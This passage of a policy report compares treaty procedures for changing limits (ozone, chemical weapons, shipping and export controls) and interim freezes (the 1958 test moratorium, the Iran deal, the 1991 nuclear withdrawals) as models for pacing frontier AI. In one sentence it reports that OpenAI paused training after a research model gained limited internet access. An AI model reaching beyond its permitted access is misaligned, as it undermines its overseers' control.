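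Under Article 2(9), the parties can adjust the limits on any substance the protocol already controls. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting, where the parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, if they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the United Nations sends formal notice. Withdrawing from the protocol takes a year's notice, so a party can't leave in time to escape an adjustment it dislikes. The parties have reached consensus each time, though a government that holds out knows the others could outvote it.

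Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

| Step | Limit on the original CFCs in developed countries | In force | Months after signature or decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol, September 1987 | Half the 1986 level from mid-1998 | January 1989 | 15 |
| London adjustment, June 1990 | Zero from 2000 | March 1991 | 8 |
| Copenhagen adjustment, November 1992 | Zero from 1996 | September 1993 | 10 |

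The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) and the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* give the dates on which the adjustments took effect. In just over five years, the parties turned a 50% cut into a ban without ratifying anything new, with an exception for uses they agreed were essential. Developed countries could still make limited amounts for developing countries until 2010.

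The parties used both procedures at the London meeting. They adjusted the limits on the original CFCs and adopted an amendment, reproduced in UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990), that brought further CFCs and several other chemicals under control. The adjustment took effect after 8 months and the amendment after 25.

The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 took about as long. It added hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs in many products and which warm the climate. Governments had been discussing proposals to control them since 2009. The amendment entered into force in January 2019, 26 months after it was adopted. Ratification explains only part of that delay, because enough states had ratified by November 2017 but the text set January 2019 as the earliest date. Even once in force, the amendment didn't bind the states that mattered most until they ratified it. China did so in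 2021 and the United States in October 2022, six years after the Kigali meeting.

### What the assessment panels do

The parties must base adjustments on expert assessments, which Article 6 of the protocol requires at least every four years. One panel covers the state of the ozone layer and another the effects of its loss on health and the environment. A third, on technology and economics, assesses which uses of a chemical have a workable substitute and what switching would cost. It also reviews requests for exemptions, such as those for asthma inhalers. Many of its members are engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals.

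The panels cannot set limits, but they give governments a shared account of what industry could manage before a meeting. In 1989 a technology panel concluded that industry could give up nearly all of the original CFCs by 2000, and a year later governments meeting in London chose 2000 as the end date.

An AI panel would depend even more on people from the industry, because a few companies hold much of the evidence about training methods. Several CFC producers also stood to gain from a ban because they expected to sell the substitutes, but AI companies have no comparable substitute for computing power.

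### Adding Novichok to the chemical weapons lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an Annex on Chemicals with three lists, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and open to inspection. Under Article XV, an ordinary amendment needs the votes of more than half of all member states, with none against, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. With 193 members, that means at least 97 ratifications, and one slow parliament could delay the amendment for every member.

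The schedules can change much faster. A member state sends a proposal to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who has 60 days to evaluate it. The OPCW's Executive Council must make a recommendation within 90 days of the proposal's arrival. If it recommends the change and no state objects during the next 90 days, the change is considered approved. It binds all members 180 days after they receive notice, about a year after the proposal was submitted. If a state objects, the proposal goes to the next annual conference of all the members, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails.

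Nobody used this procedure to change the schedules for more than 20 years, although rumours had long circulated about Novichoks, a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. On 4 March 2018, attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. According to OPCW guidance (2020), the schedules included Novichoks from 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

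| Period | Months | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March to October 2018 | 7 | No state made a formal proposal |
| October 2018 to January 2019 | 3 | The Executive Council considered an American, Canadian and Dutch proposal |
| January to April 2019 | 3 | The objection period ran until Russia objected |
| April to November 2019 | 8 | The proposal waited for the annual conference |
| November 2019 to June 2020 | 6 | The OPCW gave notice and the 180 days passed |

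States spent part of the first seven months finding out how the procedure worked. Kelle (2022) recounts in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that Guatemala, Italy and Russia itself raised the matter in April 2018. They looked to the OPCW's staff to act, without fully appreciating that only a member state could start the process. The OPCW's scientific advisers also had very little reliable information about the agents, since published descriptions of their structure contradicted one another. On 30 June a second exposure, in nearby Amesbury, led to a death. The advisers' report, published on 3 July, recommended that states consider changing the schedules.

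Russia's objection then added most of a year. In January 2019 its delegation had distanced itself from the council's decision without blocking it. The council voted down Russia's rival proposal in February, largely because one of its five parts did not meet the criteria for the strictest schedule. Burundi objected to that rejection on the same day that Russia objected to the other proposal, so both went to the conference. Russia revised its text in September, and the conference adopted the two proposals together on 27 November. Russia's objection gave it time to bargain, though not a veto. According to Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia changed its position only after the others accepted its additions.

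Canada had sponsored the change, but Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) lists it as entering into force for Canada on 5 February 2021, eight months after it bound all members under the convention. Canada presumably had to change its own rules first.

### Why the delay did not make Novichok legal

Under its general-purpose criterion, the convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it appears in a schedule. Novichok was therefore already illegal as a weapon in March 2018, but the schedules did not require states to declare work on it or admit inspectors.

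This arrangement soon proved useful. In August 2020, about ten weeks after the new schedules took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Laboratories working for the OPCW identified a nerve agent that was in none of the schedules, although it combined features of several chemicals that states had just added. Kelle takes the case as evidence that lists alone cannot put a general ban into practice. Nvidia's redesigned chips avoided American export rules in much the same way.

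An AI agreement could copy this combination. The treaty might forbid training any system intended to help make biological weapons, for example, while an annex specified which chips and data centres inspectors would check. A developer who found a gap in the annex would still be breaking the treaty. But a ban based on purpose would catch fewer of the cases that worry governments. Nobody had an innocent reason to bring a Novichok to Salisbury, whereas a company training a powerful general-purpose model can have many legitimate uses in mind.

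### Ship safety and the value of silence

Maritime governments changed their treaty procedure so that a state had to act to block an amendment rather than to accept it. Under the 1960 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, an amendment had needed acceptance by two thirds of the member states. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none ever entered into force. Few governments opposed them, but most had no reason to hurry a fire-safety rule through the legislature.

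The replacement convention of 1974 introduced tacit acceptance for its technical rules. An amendment takes effect on a fixed date unless more than a third of the member states, or states that together have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure to adopt security rules for ships and ports. They agreed on the text in December 2002, and it entered into force in July 2004.

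Tacit acceptance keeps indifferent states from holding up an amendment. It is much less effective against determined opponents, because a state can exempt itself from an amendment by objecting to it. Such an exemption matters little for lifeboat rules, but it would ruin a limit on AI if the objector were the United States or China.

### The Wassenaar deadlock

Lists that change only by consensus are far easier to block. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is an informal group of 42 states that maintain common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which are civilian goods with military uses. Members control exports of the listed items under their own laws. Changes to the lists can be quick because no parliament has to ratify them, but the European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) points out that the consensus rule gives every member, including Russia, a veto.

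The Wassenaar Arrangement has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Controls on semiconductors and quantum computers have had to go ahead outside the group. But members still agree on some changes to the lists. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records new or clearer entries for lasers, cameras, parachutes and paragliders, and the removal of some temperature sensors.

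Russia is only one reason for the slow pace. SIPRI notes that additions can take a long time even without a veto, and that in March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings. The group is still useful for working out controls that members then adopt on their own. SIPRI found that a growing number of states had done this with blocked proposals. In September 2026 the EU added advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment to its list, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The British Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) announced similar additions in October, separately from those agreed at Wassenaar.

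A government acting alone can move even faster. The American rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies took effect on the day of publication, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) invited comments for 60 days afterwards. Acting alone works for export controls because each country can restrict its own sales, but it would not work for a mutual cap on training, since neither the United States nor China can lower the other's cap by publishing a rule. China also isn't a member of Wassenaar. It applied in the 2000s, but its application stalled.

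### What states refuse to delegate

Governments dislike promising to obey rules that somebody else will write later. In Finke's analysis, states might be less willing to join an AI agreement if a council of experts decided when to relax it, because they could disagree with the council about which risks matter and would see its power as a loss of sovereignty. An American federal appeals court raised a related objection in 2006, when it held that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide were not binding American law. The court doubted that Congress could hand lawmaking to an international body in this way. Those decisions were not adjustments under Article 2(9), but a treaty that let a foreign majority tighten limits on American AI companies would probably face the same challenge.

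Treaty drafters have kept some subjects out of the quick procedure for making changes without ratification. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes its rules on challenge inspections, which one state can demand at short notice on another's territory. The Montreal Protocol excludes the addition of new substances.

Despite these exclusions, governments have delegated some large decisions, such as whether to end the production of CFCs, which the ozone treaty's parties could have decided by majority vote. Governments could accept the risk of being outvoted because substitutes were on the way and no country's security depended on CFCs. Many officials in Washington and Beijing believe that their country's security does depend on AI.

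### Which AI numbers could go in a list

The easiest numbers to delegate would be those that convert new products into units the treaty already limits. The Montreal Protocol does this with ozone-depleting potentials, which compare the damage from each chemical with that from a standard CFC:

counted amount = (tonnes of each substance × its ozone-depleting potential), added up over the group

One CFC has a potential of 0.6, so 100 tonnes of it count as 60. The parties can change these figures by adjustment as the science improves. An AI treaty could count chips in the same way:

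counted computing power = (number of chips of each type × the type's weight), added up over all types

If an H100 had a weight of 1, a chip that trained models twice as fast would have a weight of 2. Engineers could measure training speed in a laboratory, and each new chip could be added to an annex as it came on sale. A chip like the H20 would need two weights, one for training models and one for running them. Some bargaining would remain, because a low weight would favour the country that made the chip. An annex could also list tests for dangerous abilities and technical standards for monitoring equipment.

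The minimum size of cluster subject to inspection is a harder case. Lowering it from 1,000 chips to 100 could open many more laboratories, universities and perhaps military sites to foreign inspectors, even though it looks like a technical change. States would probably want to fix a range in the treaty and use a quicker procedure to set the threshold within it.

The compute cap is the number that most needs to change, but it is even harder to update this way. How far it should fall each year depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and published estimates of that rate range from 3-fold to 60-fold. A panel that chose among them would in effect be setting the cap itself, with far less expert agreement to rely on than the ozone panels had.

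The existing procedures would also be too slow. The next table shows how long they take from proposal to legal effect, including the six months' notice that the ozone treaties require, and how much algorithmic progress would reduce the value of a fixed cap in that time.

| Procedure | Months | Cap weakened by, at a factor of 3 a year | Cap weakened by, at a factor of 10 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
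| Chemical schedules, with no objection | 12 | 3 | 10 |
| London adjustment | At least 14 | 4 | 15 |
| Novichok, from the formal proposal | 20 | 6 | 46 |
| London amendment | At least 31 | 17 | 380 |

Shorter notice periods would help, but they would not stop the United States or China from blocking changes to a two-party treaty that need both to agree. Whichever country had the better training methods would have a reason to do so. Majority voting puts pressure on a reluctant government only when enough others can outvote it, and neither power is likely to join a larger treaty whose other members could tighten its limits against its will.

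The two governments could write the change into the treaty from the start. The Montreal Protocol already contained a schedule of falling limits in 1987, and the later adjustments only made the limits fall faster. An AI cap could likewise fall by a fixed factor every six months unless both governments agreed to slow it down. If the cap fell tenfold a year and methods improved only threefold, it would become about 3.3 times stricter each year than the negotiators intended. That would cost companies money, but it could be corrected. If one government refused to cooperate, the cap would keep falling instead of getting stuck.

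A government could escape such a schedule by withdrawing from the treaty. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement, so that members can react if an outsider starts building a large data centre. That is a sensible precaution, but it would let a government leave before the next six-monthly reduction took effect. Requiring a year's notice, as the ozone treaty does, would make the schedule harder to escape, but it would also make governments more reluctant to sign.

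In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio proposes that technical and political bodies should regularly review and strengthen the definitions, thresholds and tests in an AI agreement. Under her proposal, the political bodies could also impose consequences on states that ignore their commitments. For a compute cap, the technical body would be most useful for measuring how fast methods are improving and recommending a correction to the cap's schedule. Governments themselves would have to settle the cap's starting level, its rate of decline and the inspectors' powers, and ratify them in the treaty.

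## Freezes that hold the position while talks continue

A schedule of falling limits helps only once a treaty exists. To keep the technology from changing while they negotiate, governments can agree to an interim freeze at or near present levels. The 1972 Interim Agreement froze launchers but not warheads. Two other freezes covered more of the activity in dispute. The nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed 34 months later, before they had agreed on a treaty. Iran froze much of its nuclear programme in January 2014 and kept to the freeze until negotiators finished a full agreement.

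### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

On 31 March 1958, days after finishing its largest series of nuclear tests yet, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. According to the National Security Archive, this put Washington under great political pressure. President Dwight Eisenhower first wanted to know whether a ban could be verified. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a detection system was feasible. On 22 August, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations began.

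The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, and each government hurried to finish its tests before they began. The United States carried out its last test on 30 October. The Soviet Union, which had resumed testing that autumn, exploded two more devices in the first days of November.

The moratorium consisted of separate statements by the three governments about what each intended to do, with no joint written agreement. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* calls it informal. In 1959 Eisenhower extended the American suspension by two months, overruling the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. Time reported that they objected mainly because the halt held up research on compact weapons with less fallout. At the end of December Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not test unless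 the West did. From then on the moratorium had no end date.

The testing freeze was meant to protect negotiations on a complete test ban, but the talks soon stalled over underground explosions. These shake the ground much as small earthquakes do, and new American data suggested that they were harder to detect than scientists at Geneva had thought. The Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet government feared that inspectors would spy and might discover how much it had exaggerated its number of deliverable weapons.

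In March 1961 the United States and Britain offered to accept as few as 12 inspections a year in each nuclear country instead of 20, and 19 monitoring posts on Soviet territory instead of 21 (Robert Menzies, Australian prime minister, in *Statement by the Prime Minister*). The Soviet government had offered three inspections.

The moratorium probably made this dispute harder to settle. According to another report in Time, the Soviet delegation wanted an immediate halt when the talks opened, with inspection left for later. The moratorium gave the Soviets roughly that, so they had little reason to let inspectors in.

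### The Soviet resumption

On 31 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded the first weapon the next day. It tested dozens more over the next two months, including one of about 50 megatons on 30 October. Such a series takes months to prepare. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told weapons scientists on 10 July that tests would resume that autumn. Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada* reproduces a statement in which President John F. Kennedy complained that the Soviets had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation".

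The Americans were much less ready. On 16 August the US Air Force had closed the unit that supported its atmospheric tests. Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume on 5 September, and the United States set off a small explosion in Nevada on the 15th, but it did not test in the atmosphere again until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union. Scientists at Los Alamos had carried out experiments with tiny nuclear yields during the moratorium, but the United States had let its capacity for large tests run down.

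Project Syndicate describes the moratorium as fragile from the start, with weapons establishments pressing to resume testing. Detecting the violation would not have required inspectors, because instruments abroad can detect large atmospheric explosions and the Soviet government announced its decision to resume. The Americans failed to see the Soviet preparations in time, and the moratorium did not forbid such preparations.

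The three-power talks collapsed soon afterwards. A new forum of 18 countries opened in Geneva in March 1962, as a diplomat recalls in an oral history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST, 2016). In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days. They could work that fast because they left out underground tests, which removed the dispute over inspections. In February 1960, according to a chronology in Time, the United States had proposed starting with a ban on atmospheric tests, but the Soviet government refused. The treaty was signed 57 months after talks opened in 1958.

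The US government did not want to be caught unprepared again, so in 1963 it set up a programme to keep the equipment and skills for atmospheric testing ready in case the new treaty failed.

### The interim deal with Iran, 2013–2015

Iran and six powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany) agreed on the *Joint Plan of Action* in Geneva on 24 November 2013. The United States had prepared much of the four-page, politically binding text in secret talks with Iran in Oman. The dispute was mainly about enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons need about 90%. Iran had been enriching some uranium to nearly 20%, which takes most of the work needed to reach 90%.

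| What Iran promised | How inspectors checked |
|---|---|
| Enrich no uranium above 5% | Daily access to both enrichment plants, with camera records |
| Dilute half of its roughly 209 kg of near-20% material and convert the rest to oxide | Measurements of the stock |
| Install no more centrifuges, and build new ones only to replace broken ones | Visits to the workshops and stores |
| End each period with no more uranium gas enriched up to 5% than it had at the start | Measurements of the stock |
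| Put no fuel or further main components into the Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium | Visits at least once a month |

In return, the six powers promised not to impose new nuclear sanctions. They suspended some existing ones, on petrochemicals, precious metals, cars and aircraft parts, and released $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen oil revenue in instalments over six months. Some instalments depended on progress in diluting the near-20% material. The main oil and banking sanctions stayed in place.

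The freeze began on 20 January 2014, after eight weeks of further talks on how to carry it out. Negotiators expected the full agreement to take six months, but it took almost 18. They extended the freeze by four months in July 2014 and by seven in November, and then by a few days at a time until they finished on 14 July 2015. During the two long extensions, Iran kept receiving about $700 million a month of its frozen money. The freeze stayed in force until the full agreement took effect in January 2016, which avoided a gap like the one between START I and New START.

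The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carried out the inspections, reported on the freeze every month. Its reports sometimes showed Iran's uranium stock above the agreed level between deadlines, but Iran converted the excess in time. In November 2014 the agency reported that Iran had fed uranium gas into a new model of centrifuge. The United States objected, and Iran stopped. The two governments could settle the matter quickly because they could both refer to a written agreement and an inspector's report.

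### Why one freeze lasted until an agreement

| | Test moratorium | Iran deal |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Separate statements | One written text |
| Length | One year for the United States, then open-ended | Six months |
| Renewal | None after December 1959 | By agreement, with more money released |
| Verification | Each side's own instruments | Inspectors from the first day |
| Preparing to resume | Unrestricted | Limits on building centrifuges, though some research continued |
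| Duration | 34 months, no treaty | 18 months to the full agreement |

The moratorium lasted almost twice as long as the Iranian freeze needed to. If the talks with Iran had taken 34 months, that freeze might have failed too. The freeze's main advantage was that both sides still wanted something only the full agreement would provide. Iran wanted an end to the oil and banking sanctions, and the six powers wanted deeper and longer limits on enrichment.

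Short freeze periods helped because the governments had to decide repeatedly whether the talks were worth continuing. But each deadline also gave opponents a chance to challenge the deal. In December 2013, American senators introduced a bill to impose new sanctions if Iran broke the deal or the talks failed. Barack Obama threatened to veto it, and it never passed.

Inspectors could start on the first day because the IAEA had worked in Iran for decades. They also visited the workshops where Iran made centrifuges, so Iran could not easily have stockpiled thousands of new machines for when the freeze ended. The moratorium had no equivalent check on Soviet weapons laboratories.

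Iran froze its programme in exchange for money, and the six powers did not have to stop any nuclear work of their own. But an AI freeze between the United States and China would be mutual, like the moratorium, so each side would fear falling behind and neither could simply pay the other to wait.

### Calls for a pause and pauses by companies

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose one if companies did not act. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter. No major laboratory paused, and one signatory, Elon Musk, announced a new AI company in July 2023.

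The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026 asked for less, but more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed it. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). It did not ask for an immediate halt.

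OpenAI has since paused some of its own work twice. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful attempts, Axios reported. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI paused both times because of safety concerns, and neither pause was related to negotiations between governments.

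Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the main reasons were to better secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve alignment, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pre-training one generation and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders cannot easily tell, although Anthropic has begun to let in independent evaluators.

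### How six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that this delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The effect is so small because Anthropic delayed a training run without stopping research. Its staff can go on testing new methods, helped by the models they already have. When the run finally starts, it can use six more weeks of discoveries. The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those weeks. A simplified version of the calculation, much cruder than the group's model, is:

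days lost = days of delay × (1 − 1 ÷ *s*)

Here *s* is the speed of research with the new model divided by its speed with the old one. If the new model makes research 6% faster, *s* is 1.06 and a 42-day delay sets research back about 2.4 days. If it doubles the speed of research, the same delay sets research back 21 days. A pause in training would therefore matter more once each new model contributes much more to research than the last.

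Anthropic's other commitment has a larger effect in the same model. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if this practice continued while AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The wait is shorter than the training delay, but it applies to every new frontier model, so its effects accumulate.

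Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. During the wait, researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers even this approach far too timid. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from its most dangerous stage. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days.

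All these estimates depend on one group's assumptions about how AI speeds up research, and pre-training may currently matter more than the group's model implies. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its models predict unseen text after pre-training alone. Since early 2026, the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. If much of the recent progress comes from better pre-training, postponing a run could delay progress by more than two or three days. That would still give diplomats very little time compared with the 11 months of the New START talks.

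### What a freeze on AI would have to cover

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies agree on limits to this prediction error, known as pre-training loss, and not go below them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed shared measures but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, and could use the time to find better training methods. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) illustrates the first problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

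The second problem, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover call an overhang in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), is closer to what happened in 1961. During a freeze on training, researchers discover methods that nobody may yet use, and a company that breaks the freeze can apply them all at once. Soviet weapons designers similarly kept working through the moratorium and then tested the results within two months. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss, because even a temporary delay provides more time and governments could lift the limit gradually, but they would like it much more if it also restrained research on new methods.

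A freeze that lasts through a negotiation therefore has to cover both experiments and large training runs, including those for models that companies only use internally. Lifland and colleagues suggest a simple version, in which companies would have to spend all their computing power on serving customers. They could keep earning money but could not train or test anything new. The group thinks the US government could require this almost immediately, as a stopgap. Companies would still accumulate chips, so ending the freeze suddenly could bring a burst of progress.

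Governments unwilling to go that far could limit the share of computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. That would be long enough for talks as short as New START's, though AI would keep improving in the meantime.

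Checking either rule means finding out what chips are being used for, which is harder than counting them. Under the compute-cap proposal, companies would log every job, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In a longer version of the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. They believe extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. An error of that size might still let a company with hundreds of thousands of chips do a good deal of secret research.

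Governments needed eight weeks to prepare the freeze in Iran, even though inspectors were already there. At the current doubling rate, the best AI time horizon would grow by about 40% in that time. American and Chinese data centres have no such inspectors today. For a mutual freeze to be verified from the first day, the tools requested in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter would have to exist beforehand.

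One government could also stop first and invite the other to follow, as the Soviet Union did in March 1958. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it is serious, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a one-sided pause as long as the New START talks could use up most or all of that lead.

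Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried, because the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Lifland and colleagues add that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from. These are good reasons to think the United States could pause briefly without losing too much ground to China, but neither guarantees that China would respond. The Soviet halt of 1958 brought the other side into negotiations within seven months. A one-sided AI pause would need a similar time limit, with a public decision at the end on whether the talks justified extending it.

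## Agreements reached in weeks: the 1991 nuclear withdrawals and the 1986 accident convention

A one-sided step can bring a much faster response than the Soviet test halt of 1958 did. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw or destroy most of its tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons meant for battlefields and combat at sea. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures eight days later. In 1986, within five months of the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a binding treaty on reporting nuclear accidents. Governments could move this fast largely because they gave up very little that they still wanted.

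### Bush's speech and Gorbachev's reply

The two sets of promises, later called the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, were made in speeches, with no joint text. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried and failed to overthrow Gorbachev. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, immediately began discussing how to respond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*. Five weeks later Bush announced the plan from the Oval Office. He had told Gorbachev about it that day but had not negotiated it with him, and he meant to carry out the withdrawals whatever the Soviet government did.

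NATO had been planning to offer a mutual ban on nuclear artillery shells in Europe once talks on short-range weapons began. Bush said in his *Address to the Nation on Reducing United States and Soviet Nuclear Weapons* (1991) that opening those talks now "would only perpetuate these systems". The two governments had already spent months arguing about what the talks should cover, according to the CIA's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991). Soviet officials had hoped to trade their larger stock of ground-based weapons for cuts in Western aircraft that could carry nuclear bombs, but Gorbachev then gave up the ground-based weapons without that trade.

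The Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* gives the American numbers below. The Soviet deadlines come from *Gorbachev's report on the Soviet steps* (Chernyaev, 1991), a list Gorbachev presented to Bush in Madrid on 29 October.

| Weapons | American measure | Soviet pledge, October 1991 | Soviet deadline for destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range missiles and artillery | Destroy about 2,150 warheads | Destroy all | 2000 |
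| Nuclear land mines | None left to destroy | Destroy all | 1998 |
| Anti-aircraft missiles | None left to destroy | Store centrally, destroy some | 1996 |
| Ships, attack submarines and naval aircraft | Withdraw about 500 from ships and submarines, destroy about 900 depth bombs | Store centrally, destroy some | 1995 |
| Bombs for other tactical aircraft | Withdraw about 700 from Europe, after a NATO decision | Store centrally if the United States did the same | None |

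In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin took over these pledges for Russia and specified that it would destroy a third of its naval tactical weapons, half of its anti-aircraft warheads and half of its air-launched tactical weapons.

On 2 July 1992, nine months after the speech, Bush announced that American forces had completed all the planned withdrawals (*Statement on the United States Nuclear Weapons Initiative*, 1992). Destroying the warheads took much longer because the Texas plant that dismantles them had limited capacity. The United States finished in 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* (2017).

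The most urgent task on the Soviet side was to gather the weapons in one country. The Soviet Union kept tactical warheads at 146 sites, about four in ten of them outside Russia. In December 1991 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan promised to send all of theirs to Russia by 1 July 1992, and they met the deadline. A treaty would almost certainly have come too late. The Soviet Union dissolved three months after Bush's speech, and START I did not take effect until December 1994 because the new states first had to settle their status.

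NTI estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service, the deepest reduction in nuclear arsenals so far. The speeches didn't cause all of this, since Soviet forces had probably removed their tactical weapons from Eastern Europe before either president spoke.

### Why eight days were enough

Both governments feared that Moscow would lose control of Soviet warheads. The August coup had alarmed Washington, and the leaders of Ukraine and Kazakhstan resented the idea that Russia would get all the weapons. American intelligence analysts thought Gorbachev welcomed Bush's offer partly because it gave him a reason to keep the weapons under central control. Promising to destroy every nuclear artillery shell and short-range missile warhead also gave the republics less to quarrel over.

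The weapons had also lost much of their purpose. NATO had kept nuclear artillery to stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, but the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, had collapsed and Soviet troops were moving east, out of range. The weapons on ships caused trouble with allies such as New Zealand and Japan, which disliked the possibility of nuclear weapons in their ports. Soviet planners had come to believe that new conventional weapons could fill much of the same role.

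The presidents were more cautious with their long-range weapons. Each took all his country's heavy bombers and several hundred land-based missiles off alert and cancelled some new missiles, and Gorbachev lowered the planned Soviet total from START I's 6,000 warheads to 5,000, but both kept enormous strategic arsenals. According to the Los Angeles Times, Bush's plan did not affect the Trident missile submarines, any one of which could still have destroyed the 50 largest Soviet cities within half an hour. The United States would therefore have lost little security if the Soviet Union had cheated on its tactical weapons, so both governments could do without the definitions, inspections and counting rules that had filled most of START I's 600 pages.

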